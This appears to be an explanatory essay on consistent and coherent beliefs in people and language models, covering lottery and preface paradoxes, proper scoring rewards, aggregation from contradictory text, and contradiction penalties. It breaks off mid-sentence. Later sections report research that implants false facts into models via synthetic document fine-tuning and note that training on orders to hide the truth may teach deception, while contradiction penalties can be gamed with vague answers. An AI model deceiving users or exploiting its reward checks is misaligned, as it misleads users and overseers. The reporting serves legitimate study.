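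Dropping the belief that ticket 20 will lose removes the contradiction with the smallest loss in expected score. The remaining beliefs score 20 if ticket 20 wins, which has a chance of 1 in 20, and 10 otherwise, for an average of 10.5. This is only half a point below the original 11, so any larger penalty for contradictions would make the consistent beliefs score higher. But the loss is this small only if the person doesn't draw the conclusions that follow from their beliefs. The remaining beliefs imply that ticket 20 will win, and adding that belief lowers the expected score to 2.

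The inconsistent set of beliefs about these 21 statements is undominated, meaning that no other set scores at least as high whichever ticket wins and higher for at least one ticket. Such a set would have a higher expected score, because every ticket has some chance of winning. But no set has a higher expected score than the inconsistent one, which the threshold rule picks. Easwaran proves in this way that inconsistent beliefs can be undominated.

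The inconsistent beliefs also pass a betting test. Suppose that, for each of their beliefs, a person will pay 90 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the belief is true. Bets on all 21 beliefs cost $18.90 and return $20, a certain profit of $1.10. With only five lottery tickets, bets on the six corresponding beliefs would cost $5.40 and return $5, a certain loss of 40 cents. This agrees with the size bound, which requires at least ten beliefs at this threshold. In the full version of the test, the person also sells bets at the same price on statements they don't believe. Rooyakkers describes a theorem by the philosopher Daniel Rothschild about this version: a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from such a person exactly when, on some accuracy score with the same threshold, another belief set would be more accurate in every possible situation.

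### The preface paradox

It is easy to doubt that anyone should believe outright that a particular lottery ticket will lose. The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, creates the same conflict with ordinary, well-researched beliefs. Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, present it as a clash between three principles that all seem reasonable:

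- A rational person believes any statement for which they have strong enough evidence.
- A person who rationally believes A and rationally believes B may also rationally believe "A and B".
- No one can rationally believe a contradiction.

By the first principle, the author in the earlier example believes each of the 300 claims and also believes that the book contains an error. If the author applies the second principle repeatedly, they end up believing that all 300 claims are true and that one of them is false, which the third principle forbids.

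Many philosophers, including Easwaran, reject the second principle. Joining beliefs adds up their risks of error, so a conjunction of many probable statements can be very improbable. But Lissia and Sprenger show that the problem also arises from modus ponens, the rule that infers "B" from "A" and "if A then B". The belief that at least one of the 300 claims is false is equivalent to "if claim 300 is true, then at least one of the first 299 is false". The author believes claim 300, so modus ponens gives the belief that at least one of the first 299 is false. Repeating this step removes one claim at a time until the author believes that claim 1 is false, which contradicts the author's original belief that it is true.

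This reasoning goes wrong because each step slightly lowers the probability of the conclusion, and these drops add up. With each claim at 0.99, as before, the belief that the book contains an error has a probability of about 0.95 at the start. The probability falls below 0.9 after 71 steps, and the final conclusion, that claim 1 is false, has a probability of 0.01.

With the lottery's scoring, each claim in the book has an expected score of 0.90, and the belief that the book contains an error has an expected score of about 0.51. The inconsistent author therefore expects about 270.5 points. Giving up one claim would lower that total by 0.90, while giving up the belief in an error would lower it by only about 0.51. To become consistent with the smallest loss, the author would therefore give up the belief that the book contains an error, even though it probably does.

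Easwaran and the philosopher Branden Fitelson argue for replacing the demand for consistency with a weaker one, that a belief set be undominated. For people who take a side on every question, consistent beliefs always meet this demand, because there is a possible situation in which they are all true. Beliefs that are each probable enough on the evidence also meet it, as long as the evidence leaves every situation some chance. Under the weaker demand, the author therefore doesn't have to choose between logic and the evidence. The demand still rules out believing both A and not-A when W is greater than R. It also rules out believing A but not B when A implies B and the two aren't equivalent, because believing B instead would do at least as well in every situation and better in some.

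Avoiding domination doesn't make a belief set good. Daoust (2020) distinguishes a strong reading of dominance arguments, on which one ought to be consistent, from a weak reading, on which they only rule out inconsistent options. In the lottery, suppose someone is convinced that ticket 20 will win and all the others will lose. Their beliefs are undominated because no other set scores better if ticket 20 does win, but their expected score of 2 is still terrible.

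### Replies in defence of consistency

Philosophers who defend consistency as a requirement include Ryan, Nelkin, and Douven and Williamson. The classic argument, as Leitgeb and Pettigrew state it, is that beliefs aim at truth and inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true.

Which set of beliefs is better depends on the goal. If the goal is to have no false beliefs, the 21 lottery beliefs are sure to fail, while the set without ticket 20 has a 1 in 20 chance of success. If the goal is the highest total, the inconsistent set is better. Developers face the same choice when they design a reward. Rewarding a model only if every claim in a long answer is right would favour consistency within that answer, but it would no longer be a truth reward, because it would not score each claim separately. It would also encourage the model to assert very little, since the safest lottery belief is that one ticket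 wins.

Another defence of consistency is that high probability isn't enough for belief. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, describes a prison yard in which all but one of the prisoners attack a guard. Uncle Vic was in the yard, so he was very probably an attacker, but it seems wrong to blame him on these numbers alone. A letter from Aunt Agnes saying that she saw him take part could justify blame, even if it left us slightly less confident than the numbers do. If outright belief requires evidence like the letter, nobody should believe that a particular lottery ticket will lose, so the lottery no longer produces inconsistent beliefs.

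This reply doesn't help with the preface, and Littlejohn himself rejects the consistency requirement. He imagines friends who each write an interesting fact in a visitor's book, until the last one writes that an earlier entry is mistaken. Each belief rests on a friend's word rather than on bare statistics. Refusing to believe the last entry would be dogmatic, doubting one particular earlier entry would be arbitrary, and believing none of them would be too sceptical. A rational reader also can't believe all the entries except the false one without knowing which it is. Believing every entry seems the most reasonable response, even though the reader knows that they conflict.

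Some philosophers keep consistency by weakening what belief means. On their view, a belief is one's best guess at the answer to the question under discussion. Suppose Venus Williams has a 40 percent chance of winning a tournament and no one else has more than 10 percent. The best answer to "Who will win?" is Venus, but the best answer to "Will Venus win?" is no. These don't count as inconsistent beliefs because they answer different questions. This leaves only a weak consistency requirement, which would not, for example, require a model's answers to agree when researchers ask it related questions in separate conversations. Littlejohn objects that best guesses don't affect our emotions the way beliefs do. A fan whose best guess is that Venus won is not pleased that she won until the fan believes it.

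The most practical worry is about reasoning, since we want beliefs partly to use as premises. Lissia and Sprenger point out that anyone who gives up the rule for combining beliefs must explain which inferences remain safe. Their own solution restricts such rules instead of abandoning them. High credence can still justify belief, but is no longer necessary for it. Easwaran's scoring doesn't directly address this worry, because it scores each belief only on whether it is true and gives no credit for what someone could infer from it.

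The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that consistency matters in itself. According to Daoust, Kolodny thinks we should care about gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones, or at least about following the evidence about which are true. On this view, a person who believes both A and not-A is mistaken because the evidence cannot support both. Easwaran partly agrees, since he derives his ban on contradictory pairs entirely from scoring beliefs one at a time, but he thinks the ban is a real rule about how beliefs should fit together. If Kolodny is right, a contradiction is useful evidence that something is wrong, but removing it is worthwhile only if the beliefs become more accurate or better supported.

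### Why the best credences are coherent

A proper scoring rule gives people no reason to misreport their credences. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with the squared distance from the truth, which is the basis of the Brier score. If your credence in an event is 0.6, you expect a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. In general, if your credence is p and you report q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

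Other plausible scores lack this property. If the penalty is the plain distance from the truth, someone with a credence of 0.6 can lower their expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47 by reporting 0.65, so the score rewards exaggeration. Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* gives a more extreme example with a fair die. Someone who gives each face a credence of 1/6 is 5/6 away from the truth about the face that comes up and 1/6 away on each of the other five, for a total of about 1.67. Someone who gives every face a credence of 0 has a total of only 1, whichever face comes up. They get the lower penalty even though they are certain that no face will come up, which is absurd.

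Joyce's theorem, that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever happens, is not limited to squared distance. Predd and colleagues proved it for proper scores in general. They also proved that no alternative dominates a coherent set. Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.95 that it will snow in Leeds but only 0.55 that it will snow in England. This is incoherent, because snow in Leeds is snow in England. The table compares the forecast with two coherent ones, using squared distance:

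| | Incoherent: Leeds 0.95, England 0.55 | Coherent: Leeds 0.6, England 0.9 | Coherent: both 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow in Leeds | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Snow in England but not Leeds | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| No snow in England | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent forecasts do better than the incoherent one in all three situations, but neither is better than the other in all of them. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two the forecaster should adopt.

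The proof is geometric. Each set of credences is a point with one coordinate per statement, and each possible situation is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of the situation points. For the statements "rain" and "no rain", the two situations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the straight line between them. The incoherent credences from the earlier rain example, (0.9, 0.6), lie off the line. Their coherent replacement, (0.65, 0.35), is the nearest point on the line and is closer to both ends than the original credences are. The same argument works for other proper scores, with squared distance replaced by a more general measure called a Bregman divergence.

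Predd and colleagues assume that the score is continuous and that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the individual statements. Joyce proves a related theorem without requiring a sum, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines how far the result extends. Aaron Bronfman raises a more philosophical objection. Different reasonable scores may recommend different coherent replacements, so an incoherent person might have no single replacement that is better by every reasonable score. Joyce answers that the objection fails if one score is correct in a given context. The objection also has little force in training, where the developers have already chosen a score.

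Credences are undominated exactly when they are coherent, but yes-or-no beliefs can be undominated and still inconsistent. This is because coherent credences can put every member of a large set of beliefs above the threshold even when those beliefs can't all be true.

### From the best score to a trained model

The theorem describes which credences are best, but training only improves a model's average score on the questions it receives. A proper score doesn't cover questions that developers never ask, and it gives the model no signal that two of its answers conflict.

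The pressure to remove small errors is also weak. Missing the right probability by d adds only d² to the expected penalty. If two credences should add up to 1 but their sum is off by 0.064, as Jev's was on average, the conflict may add as little as 0.001 to the expected penalty for each answer. Training may make more progress by improving the model elsewhere.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. A model is calibrated if, for example, 60 percent of the statements to which it gives 0.6 are true. Suppose home teams win 60 of 100 football matches. When asked whether the home team will win, a model always answers 0.6. When asked whether the home team will fail to win, it uses information about the visiting team. It answers 0.7 for 40 matches, of which the home team fails to win 28, and 0.2 for the other 60, of which the home team fails to win 12. Both sets of answers are perfectly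 calibrated, but the two credences add up to 1.3 for some matches and 0.8 for others. Using the same information for the first question would improve the model's average Brier score on that question from 0.24 to 0.18, so a proper score does favour the coherent answers, but the model still has to learn to use the information for both questions.

### Rewards that score confidence

The usual reward for correct answers doesn't score credences at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that it pays the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and that a wrong answer costs no more than declining to answer. They trained a model to state its confidence q along with its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

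- A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)².
- A wrong answer earns −q².

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer therefore earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 0.5, the figures are 0.75 and −0.25. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, which gives p². Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

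The reward needs both parts. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one, which is also proper, can bring this problem back. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a certainly wrong answer stated with zero confidence would get 0. Damani and colleagues show that the guarantee holds for bounded proper scores, which limit the size of the penalty.

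The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

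| | No further training | Correctness reward | Correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, other sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Scoring confidence greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained only for correctness got 63 percent of its answers right and had a calibration error of 0.37, as one would expect if it stated 100 percent confidence every time. Most of the improvement came from the reward, though some came from prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty. When the researchers gave that prompt to the model trained only for correctness, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34.

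*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same combination of correctness and Brier score but also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a reward based only on the Brier score with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's possible answers are. It evaluates the results by calibration and by how well stated uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, but a calibrated model can still be incoherent, as the football example shows.

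Damani and colleagues tested one form of coherence. They sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's average confidence in each different answer. Since only one can be right, the total should not exceed 1. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the confidence score had totals clustered around 1. On other question sets, both trained models had totals above 1, though this model's were closer to 1.

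This is direct evidence that a reward which never compares answers can make a model's credences more coherent. But much of the improvement may come from lower confidence. If a model states 100 percent confidence in everything, its confidences in two different answers add up to 2, and any reduction in confidence lowers that total. The test also covers only rival answers to one question, so it doesn't show whether the model's credences across different questions obey the rules for conjunctions and conditional probabilities.

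## What does training on contradictory text do to a model's beliefs?

A model learns to predict text by a great many people before developers reward it for correct or well-calibrated answers. These people disagree with each other, so a model that learns from all of them can end up with inconsistent beliefs, even if each person's beliefs are consistent.

### How consistent authors produce an inconsistent majority

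Suppose three guidebook writers describe the same museum. A is the statement that the museum is open on Mondays, and B is the statement that it has a café.

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First writer | true | true | true |
| Second writer | true | false | false |
| Third writer | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

Even if each writer is consistent, a majority can accept A, a majority can accept B, and a majority can reject "A and B", which makes the majority views inconsistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a court in which most judges think the defendant meets the first of two conditions for liability, most think she meets the second, and most think she isn't liable. The verdict then depends on whether the court counts votes on the conditions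 or on liability itself.

If each person in a group is consistent, majorities can't accept both a statement and its negation, because any two majorities share at least one person, who would have to accept both. Three majorities may have no one in common, so the dilemma can arise, but only when the statements include a minimal inconsistent subset with at least three members. *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) points out that any logic that extends classical logic has the same problem, so a richer language doesn't help.

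A language model learns how often different continuations occur in its training text. If two-thirds of the relevant sentences say that the museum opens on Mondays, the best prediction gives that statement a probability of about 2/3. Someone who asks the model three yes-or-no questions and takes the more probable answer each time will get the majority's inconsistent beliefs.

The probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are coherent because they are an average of three possible situations. As in the lottery, the conflict appears only when we turn them into yes-or-no beliefs.

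This defence fails if the writers don't all address the same questions. Suppose the first writer publishes nothing, the second writes only that the museum opens on Mondays (A) and that "A and B" is false, and the third writes only that it has a café (B) and that "A and B" is false. Every sentence about A alone or B alone then affirms it, while every sentence about "A and B" denies it. A model that matched these frequencies would have incoherent credences too.

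### A test with simulated authors

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested whether models form beliefs in this way. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items, which can be pictured as tennis players ranked by height. The authors wrote short texts in a tiny artificial language, comparing two players at a time and often drawing conclusions. For example, an author might conclude that player 2 is taller than player 9 because player 2 is taller than player 1, who is taller than player 9. In half of the societies, authors could only compare players fairly close in their ranking, so much of what they believed had to be inferred.

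Betz and Richardson trained a new model on about 100,000 texts from each society. To measure a belief, they hid the symbol for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and recorded the probability the model gave each. These probabilities were close to the share of authors on each side when most authors had a view they could express, but less close when many authors were silent.

The models also inherited the societies' conflicts. Betz and Richardson checked constraints that each involved three comparisons that can't all be true, and some models broke as many as one in five. Models tended to break more constraints when the authors' vote shares also broke more, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson attribute the models' inconsistency to vote-like aggregation because they see no other explanation. But the correlation accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation between models, so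 other causes, such as imperfect learning, could explain much of it.

Their constraint is also stricter than the probability axioms. It requires the two lowest of the three probabilities to add up to no more than 1, while the axioms only require all three to add up to no more than 2. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, for example, violate the constraint but satisfy the axioms. The experiment is therefore better evidence about yes-or-no beliefs than about the coherence of credences.

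It is unclear how much of the inconsistency in ordinary language models comes from contradictory training text. Betz and Richardson mention that XLM-RoBERTa put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Hardly anyone believes that Paris is north of Warsaw, so disagreement among writers is a poor explanation for that mistake.

### Training a model on its own conclusions

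Betz and Richardson then reduced the conflicts by training the models on text that they had written themselves. The procedure had 600 steps, and each step worked as follows:

1. Choose 200 prompts from statements that the model strongly believes.
2. Have the model write five continuations of each prompt.
3. Keep the sentences from the texts that the model scores as most probable.
4. Hide "taller" or "shorter" in these sentences and train the model to fill it in.

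This procedure neither checks for contradictions nor penalises them. Even so, in societies of 15 authors with diverse views and a limited range of comparisons, the share of broken constraints fell from about 15 percent to less than 4 percent. The same amount of further training on the authors' texts did not produce a comparable improvement.

The likely reason is that the models had learned to write arguments. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to "player 2 is taller than player 1" and to "player 1 is taller than player 9", but only 0.3 to "player 2 is taller than player 9". If it starts from the first two statements, it may write the third as their conclusion, and training on that sentence raises its probability. Betz and Richardson found that the models sometimes wrote sentences to which they gave a low probability.

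A model could also avoid conflicts by becoming unsure of everything. The models' probabilities moved sharply towards 0.5 at first, but they later became more extreme again while the conflicts kept declining. The simulated societies had no true ranking of the players, so the experiment can't show whether the beliefs became more accurate. If a model starts from a false belief, training on its conclusions could spread the error.

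### Two stored versions of one fact

Contradictory text may not leave a model with a single compromise belief. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four language models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that differed in one detail, such as which university the person attended.

To find out where the conflict arises, Pham and colleagues compared each model with a copy trained on only one version of every biography. They decoded a prediction from each layer, or successive stage of the model's computation. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, certainty rose similarly in both copies until about layer 40. After that, the copy trained on conflicting biographies became less certain, while the other continued to become more certain.

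Pham and colleagues then replaced the output of one attention layer in the conflicted copy with the corresponding output from the other copy. Even at the best layer, this changed GPT-2 XL's answer only about a fifth of the time for invented people, and worked less well for conflicts about real people and events. They found no component that resolves conflicts in general, and they suggest that separate parts of the network may store the competing facts. If so, the wording of a question could determine which of two incompatible beliefs appears in a model's answer.

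### Whether prediction favours the truth

If a model simply reproduced the frequencies in its training text, it would produce a falsehood as often as the truth when both appeared equally often. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models favor correct answers for reasons other than frequency by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

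One problem was to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In one version of the training text, the errors were random, so the wrong answer might be 2x + 11. In another, the errors always followed a false rule that a model can learn, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5.

Comparing the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer can make a model appear to prefer the right answer when it has no preference, because errors can take many forms. Suppose a model has no preference and assigns half of its probability to the right answer and 5 percent to each of ten wrong ones. The right answer then has 0.50/0.55, or about 91 percent, of the probability it shares with any one wrong answer. Krestnikov therefore compared the right answer with all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce, so that 50 percent means no preference.

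A model with 86 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) assigned the right answer 59.0 percent of the probability against random errors. The figure would have been 77.6 percent if the right answer had been compared only with the wrong answer actually generated. Against the false rule, the right answer received 48.8 percent, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50 to differences in answer length. A second set of problems gave nearly the same results, 59.4 and 50.1 percent. In smaller models, the preference for right answers over random errors was less reliable and appeared on only one of the two sets.

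The vote account is therefore roughly right for these models, except that scattered errors have somewhat less influence than their frequency would suggest. Frequency also matters a great deal. The models preferred the false answer in 72 percent of comparisons when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent when 80 percent did.

Krestnikov first attributed the preference to compression, arguing that a model favours the truth because one correct rule takes less space to store than a jumble of errors. The main evidence came from an experiment that randomly assigned each problem one of several false rules. The right answer beat a single wrong answer in 79 percent of comparisons when there were two false rules, and in 90 percent when there were ten.

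The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, withdraws this experiment as evidence for compression. With more false rules, each wrong answer had a smaller share of the probability, so the right answer could more easily exceed any single one. The right answer's share against all the wrong answers together fell from 47.8 to 38.7 percent. Compression may still be part of the explanation, but Krestnikov no longer claims to have measured it.

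A newer experiment changes how predictable the errors are while scoring the right answer against the same list of possible wrong ones, about 17 per problem. In one version, the wrong answer in the training text is chosen at random. In another, the last digit of one number in the problem determines how far the wrong answer is from the right one, according to a fixed table. A model can learn this pattern and predict the error. Krestnikov calls whatever picks the error a "selector". With 474 million parameters, the results were:

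| What determines the wrong answer | Share held by the right answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| A calculation on all the numbers, which the models never learned | 54.8% |
| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |

So the right answer did worst when the error was easiest to predict. The same contrast between chance and a single digit appeared in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

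The right answer still held 65 percent against the wrong answer that the pattern picks, so the result doesn't show that the models preferred the predictable falsehood. The right answer's share of the whole list may have fallen below 50 percent because the models were less sure of the arithmetic or because they shifted towards the false system, and the data that Krestnikov saved can't be used to tell which. The models trained on random errors were also given different problems from those trained on predictable errors.

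These models are small and were trained on a narrow kind of mathematics, so we can infer little about large commercial models from the percentages. The results do suggest that training a model to predict text favors true statements only weakly, and perhaps not at all when the falsehoods follow a pattern. A popular myth that many writers repeat in the same form would be harder to filter out than many unrelated mistakes.

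### How far an implanted falsehood spreads

Developers can also introduce contradictions after the main training by fine-tuning a model on a claim that conflicts with what it already believes. If the new belief replaces the old one but related beliefs stay the same, the model becomes inconsistent.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true. They tested whether the belief had spread by giving the model tasks that depended on it indirectly:

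- writing code for a smart oven, which needs a baking temperature;
- describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, without any mention of cakes at 450°F;
- estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.

For most of the false facts, the model's answers fitted the implanted belief better than the true one. The belief also tended to persist when another model argued against it, and having reasoning models think for longer made little difference. One reasoning model's output described 350°F as the common advice but still gave 450°F as the answer.

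Some of this spread may come from direct teaching. Slocum and colleagues based the documents on a detailed description of a world where the claim is true, including its possible implications, so a model trained on them doesn't have to work out every consequence itself. Varied documents spread the belief better than paraphrases of the same description. This fits the explanation, though variety could also help a model to generalise.

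Another method, which edits the parts of the network associated with a fact, was much less successful and often implanted one aspect or consequence of the claim without the rest. Stating the claim in the prompt affected related answers, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged.

Claims that contradict basic knowledge were the hardest to implant. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used this law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Both beliefs were evidently still available, and the task determined which one the model used.

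Fine-tuning can also change beliefs that have no logical connection to the claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, whether 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as a substance called orrenite, were real or fictional. The score was the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, so a perfect score was 1. Training on documents about a single false fact lowered the score from 0.938 to 0.620. The models still recognised real things, so the drop came from treating invented things as real.

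This damage barely affected scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. Sutradhar and Roger also measured how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when they decoded the model's internal activations. A model trained on one false fact still showed these signs of disbelief for other false facts. It had become too likely to treat unfamiliar things as real, but it still distinguished true from false.

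Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each fact in a marked part of the prompt. The model often acted on a new false fact placed there, and it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

### When the old belief survives

A model can learn to give false answers without losing its knowledge of the right ones. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and compared three readouts on new questions. The model's written answers were wrong in the way it had been taught, but its multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the right answers. A truth probe separated right answers from wrong ones less well than before training. Because these readouts disagree, there is no single answer to whether such a model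 believes what it was taught.

The way training data presents a falsehood affects how much of the model's original belief survives. For 12 recent events, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made two sets of training answers that asserted the same false outcome. They wrote one set under an instruction to assert the outcome and never admit it was false, and the other under a coherent story about a world where it had happened. They removed the instruction and the story before training. After training on the story-based answers, the probe usually rated the false outcome as truer than the real one, while more of the original belief remained after training on the instruction-based answers.

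Models that kept more of the true belief also gave more harmful or otherwise concerning answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 across the events in the instructed set, leaving out one exception about Pluto. The story produced fewer such answers than the instruction for 11 of the 12 events. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the conflict between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true causes the bad behaviour.

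The evidence for that cause is incomplete. The story led to fewer concerning answers than the instruction even when the same amount of the true belief remained, so something else about the training data must matter. Answers written under an order to hide the truth may teach a model to be deceptive, whether or not its own beliefs conflict.

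## How does a penalty on contradictions work, and what does it change?

A contradiction penalty lowers a model's score when its answers to related questions conflict. In experiments, such penalties have sharply reduced the kinds of conflict they target, but other kinds have sometimes become more common. The penalty doesn't indicate which of two conflicting beliefs is true, and a model can avoid it by giving vague or uninformative answers. Adding a reward for true answers prevents most of these evasions, but only on the questions it covers, and it does little to discourage vague answers.

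### What single-answer training leaves out

Pre-training never compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows how this can leave a model with contradictory probabilities. Suppose two writers produce equal amounts of text about a museum. One believes that it opens on Mondays and writes formally 80 percent of the time. The other believes that it doesn't and writes informally 80 percent of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give "the museum opens on Mondays" a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. A bookmaker could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true for 20 cents in an informal conversation, sell it back to the model for 80 cents in a formal one, and keep 60 cents whether or not the museum opens on Mondays.

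These predictions are correct for the training text, where style is evidence of who is writing, so more text or a larger model would not help. But a user's style has no bearing on when the museum opens, and the prediction score doesn't reflect this.

Training on correct answers can leave the same gap. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) covers vision models that choose among options. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.3 should give the merged option "cat or dog" 0.8. Fine-tuning on the correct labels raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, but a measure of how far the answers violated such rules also rose, from 14.8 to 19.3. The model had become more confident about each question separately, and it gave almost no probability to merged options that it didn't pick. The researchers therefore trained directly on the merged questions.

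### A combined objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should score groups of related answers as well as single ones. They show that many existing methods fit one formula:

T + λ × E[φ]

T is the score for single answers, which may be a truth reward. The consistency function φ takes a group of related answers and returns 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they conflict. E[φ] is the average of φ over the answers a model might give, and the weight λ sets the size of the penalty for a conflict. Computing φ requires knowing whether the answers agree, which is often easier than knowing which of them are right.

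Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is the museum open on Mondays?" with probability 0.8 and to "Is it closed on Mondays?" with probability 0.3, in separate conversations. Both answers are "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, and both are "no" with probability 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14. The answers therefore conflict 38 percent of the time, and E[φ] is −0.38. Pres and colleagues describe three ways to act on this:

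- With a hard constraint, the aim is to maximise T subject to E[φ] = 0, so no gain elsewhere can make up for a conflict. Gradual training can't easily enforce this, so developers usually do it when the model is in use, by sampling answers and discarding groups that conflict. Here they would discard 38 percent of the pairs.
- With a soft penalty, the aim is to maximise T + λE[φ]. A conflict then has a price, which a large enough gain in T can outweigh. Reinforcement learning can use φ directly as a reward.
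- With a projection, the aim is to maximise T − min KL(q‖p). Here p is the model's distribution over possible groups of answers, q ranges over all distributions without conflicts, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In the example, the nearest q keeps the two consistent pairs in their present ratio of 0.56 to 0.06, so "open" gets about 0.90 and "closed" about 0.10. The distance is −ln 0.62, or 0.48.

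Developers usually approximate the projection by sampling answers and training on the consistent ones. If one round reached its target exactly, the model's two probabilities would add up to 1, but answers from separate conversations would still conflict about 17 percent of the time. Further rounds would push the probabilities towards 1 and 0. Penalising conflicts between sampled yes-or-no answers therefore pushes a model towards certainty, even when its credences are already coherent.

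Filtering also has practical drawbacks. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes trying it on models that judge cases against several rules. The models contradicted themselves so often that consistent examples were hard to collect, and training on them generalised poorly to new cases. The researchers switched to a reward that compares a model's verdict on a whole set of rules with the original model's separate verdicts on each rule. Those separate verdicts stay fixed, so the model can't earn the reward by changing them to match.

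φ determines which conflicts count. Many systems compare statements two at a time, so they miss conflicts like the one among the beliefs about the Leeds, York and Hull trains. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, trained a small network to score whole sets of statements, and it detected inconsistent sets better than GPT-4o, a much larger model. But a learned φ can make mistakes, and a model trained against it could learn to exploit them.

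### The lottery with a penalty

In the 20-ticket lottery, a φ that compares beliefs in pairs would not detect the conflict, which arises only when all 21 beliefs are taken together. Suppose a developer instead subtracts λ whenever the whole set is inconsistent. As before, a true belief scores 1 point and a false one scores −9, so the inconsistent set now scores 11 − λ. Dropping the belief that ticket 20 will lose makes the set consistent and gives an expected score of 10.5, which is better if λ is above 0.5.

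The choice of ticket 20 is arbitrary, because dropping the belief about any other ticket instead gives the same score of 10.5. It is also usually wrong, because another ticket wins in 19 draws out of 20. In those draws, the model has dropped its true belief that ticket 20 will lose and kept its false belief that the winning ticket will lose.

A stricter penalty could also apply when a model fails to believe what follows from its other beliefs. Dropping only the belief that ticket 20 will lose would then still be penalized, because the remaining beliefs imply that ticket 20 will win. Among sets that avoid this stricter penalty, the best ones drop the beliefs that two of the tickets will lose, for an expected score of 10. The model then believes that one ticket will win, but its beliefs no longer imply which one. This score is one point lower than the original 11, so dropping the two beliefs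 is better only if λ exceeds 1.

### Training on logical rules

In 2019, *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) turned logical rules into training penalties, each with its own weight λ. It showed that ordinary training on correct labels is a special case, in which the rule is that the label is true. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, applied a similar idea to language models, using rules such as these:

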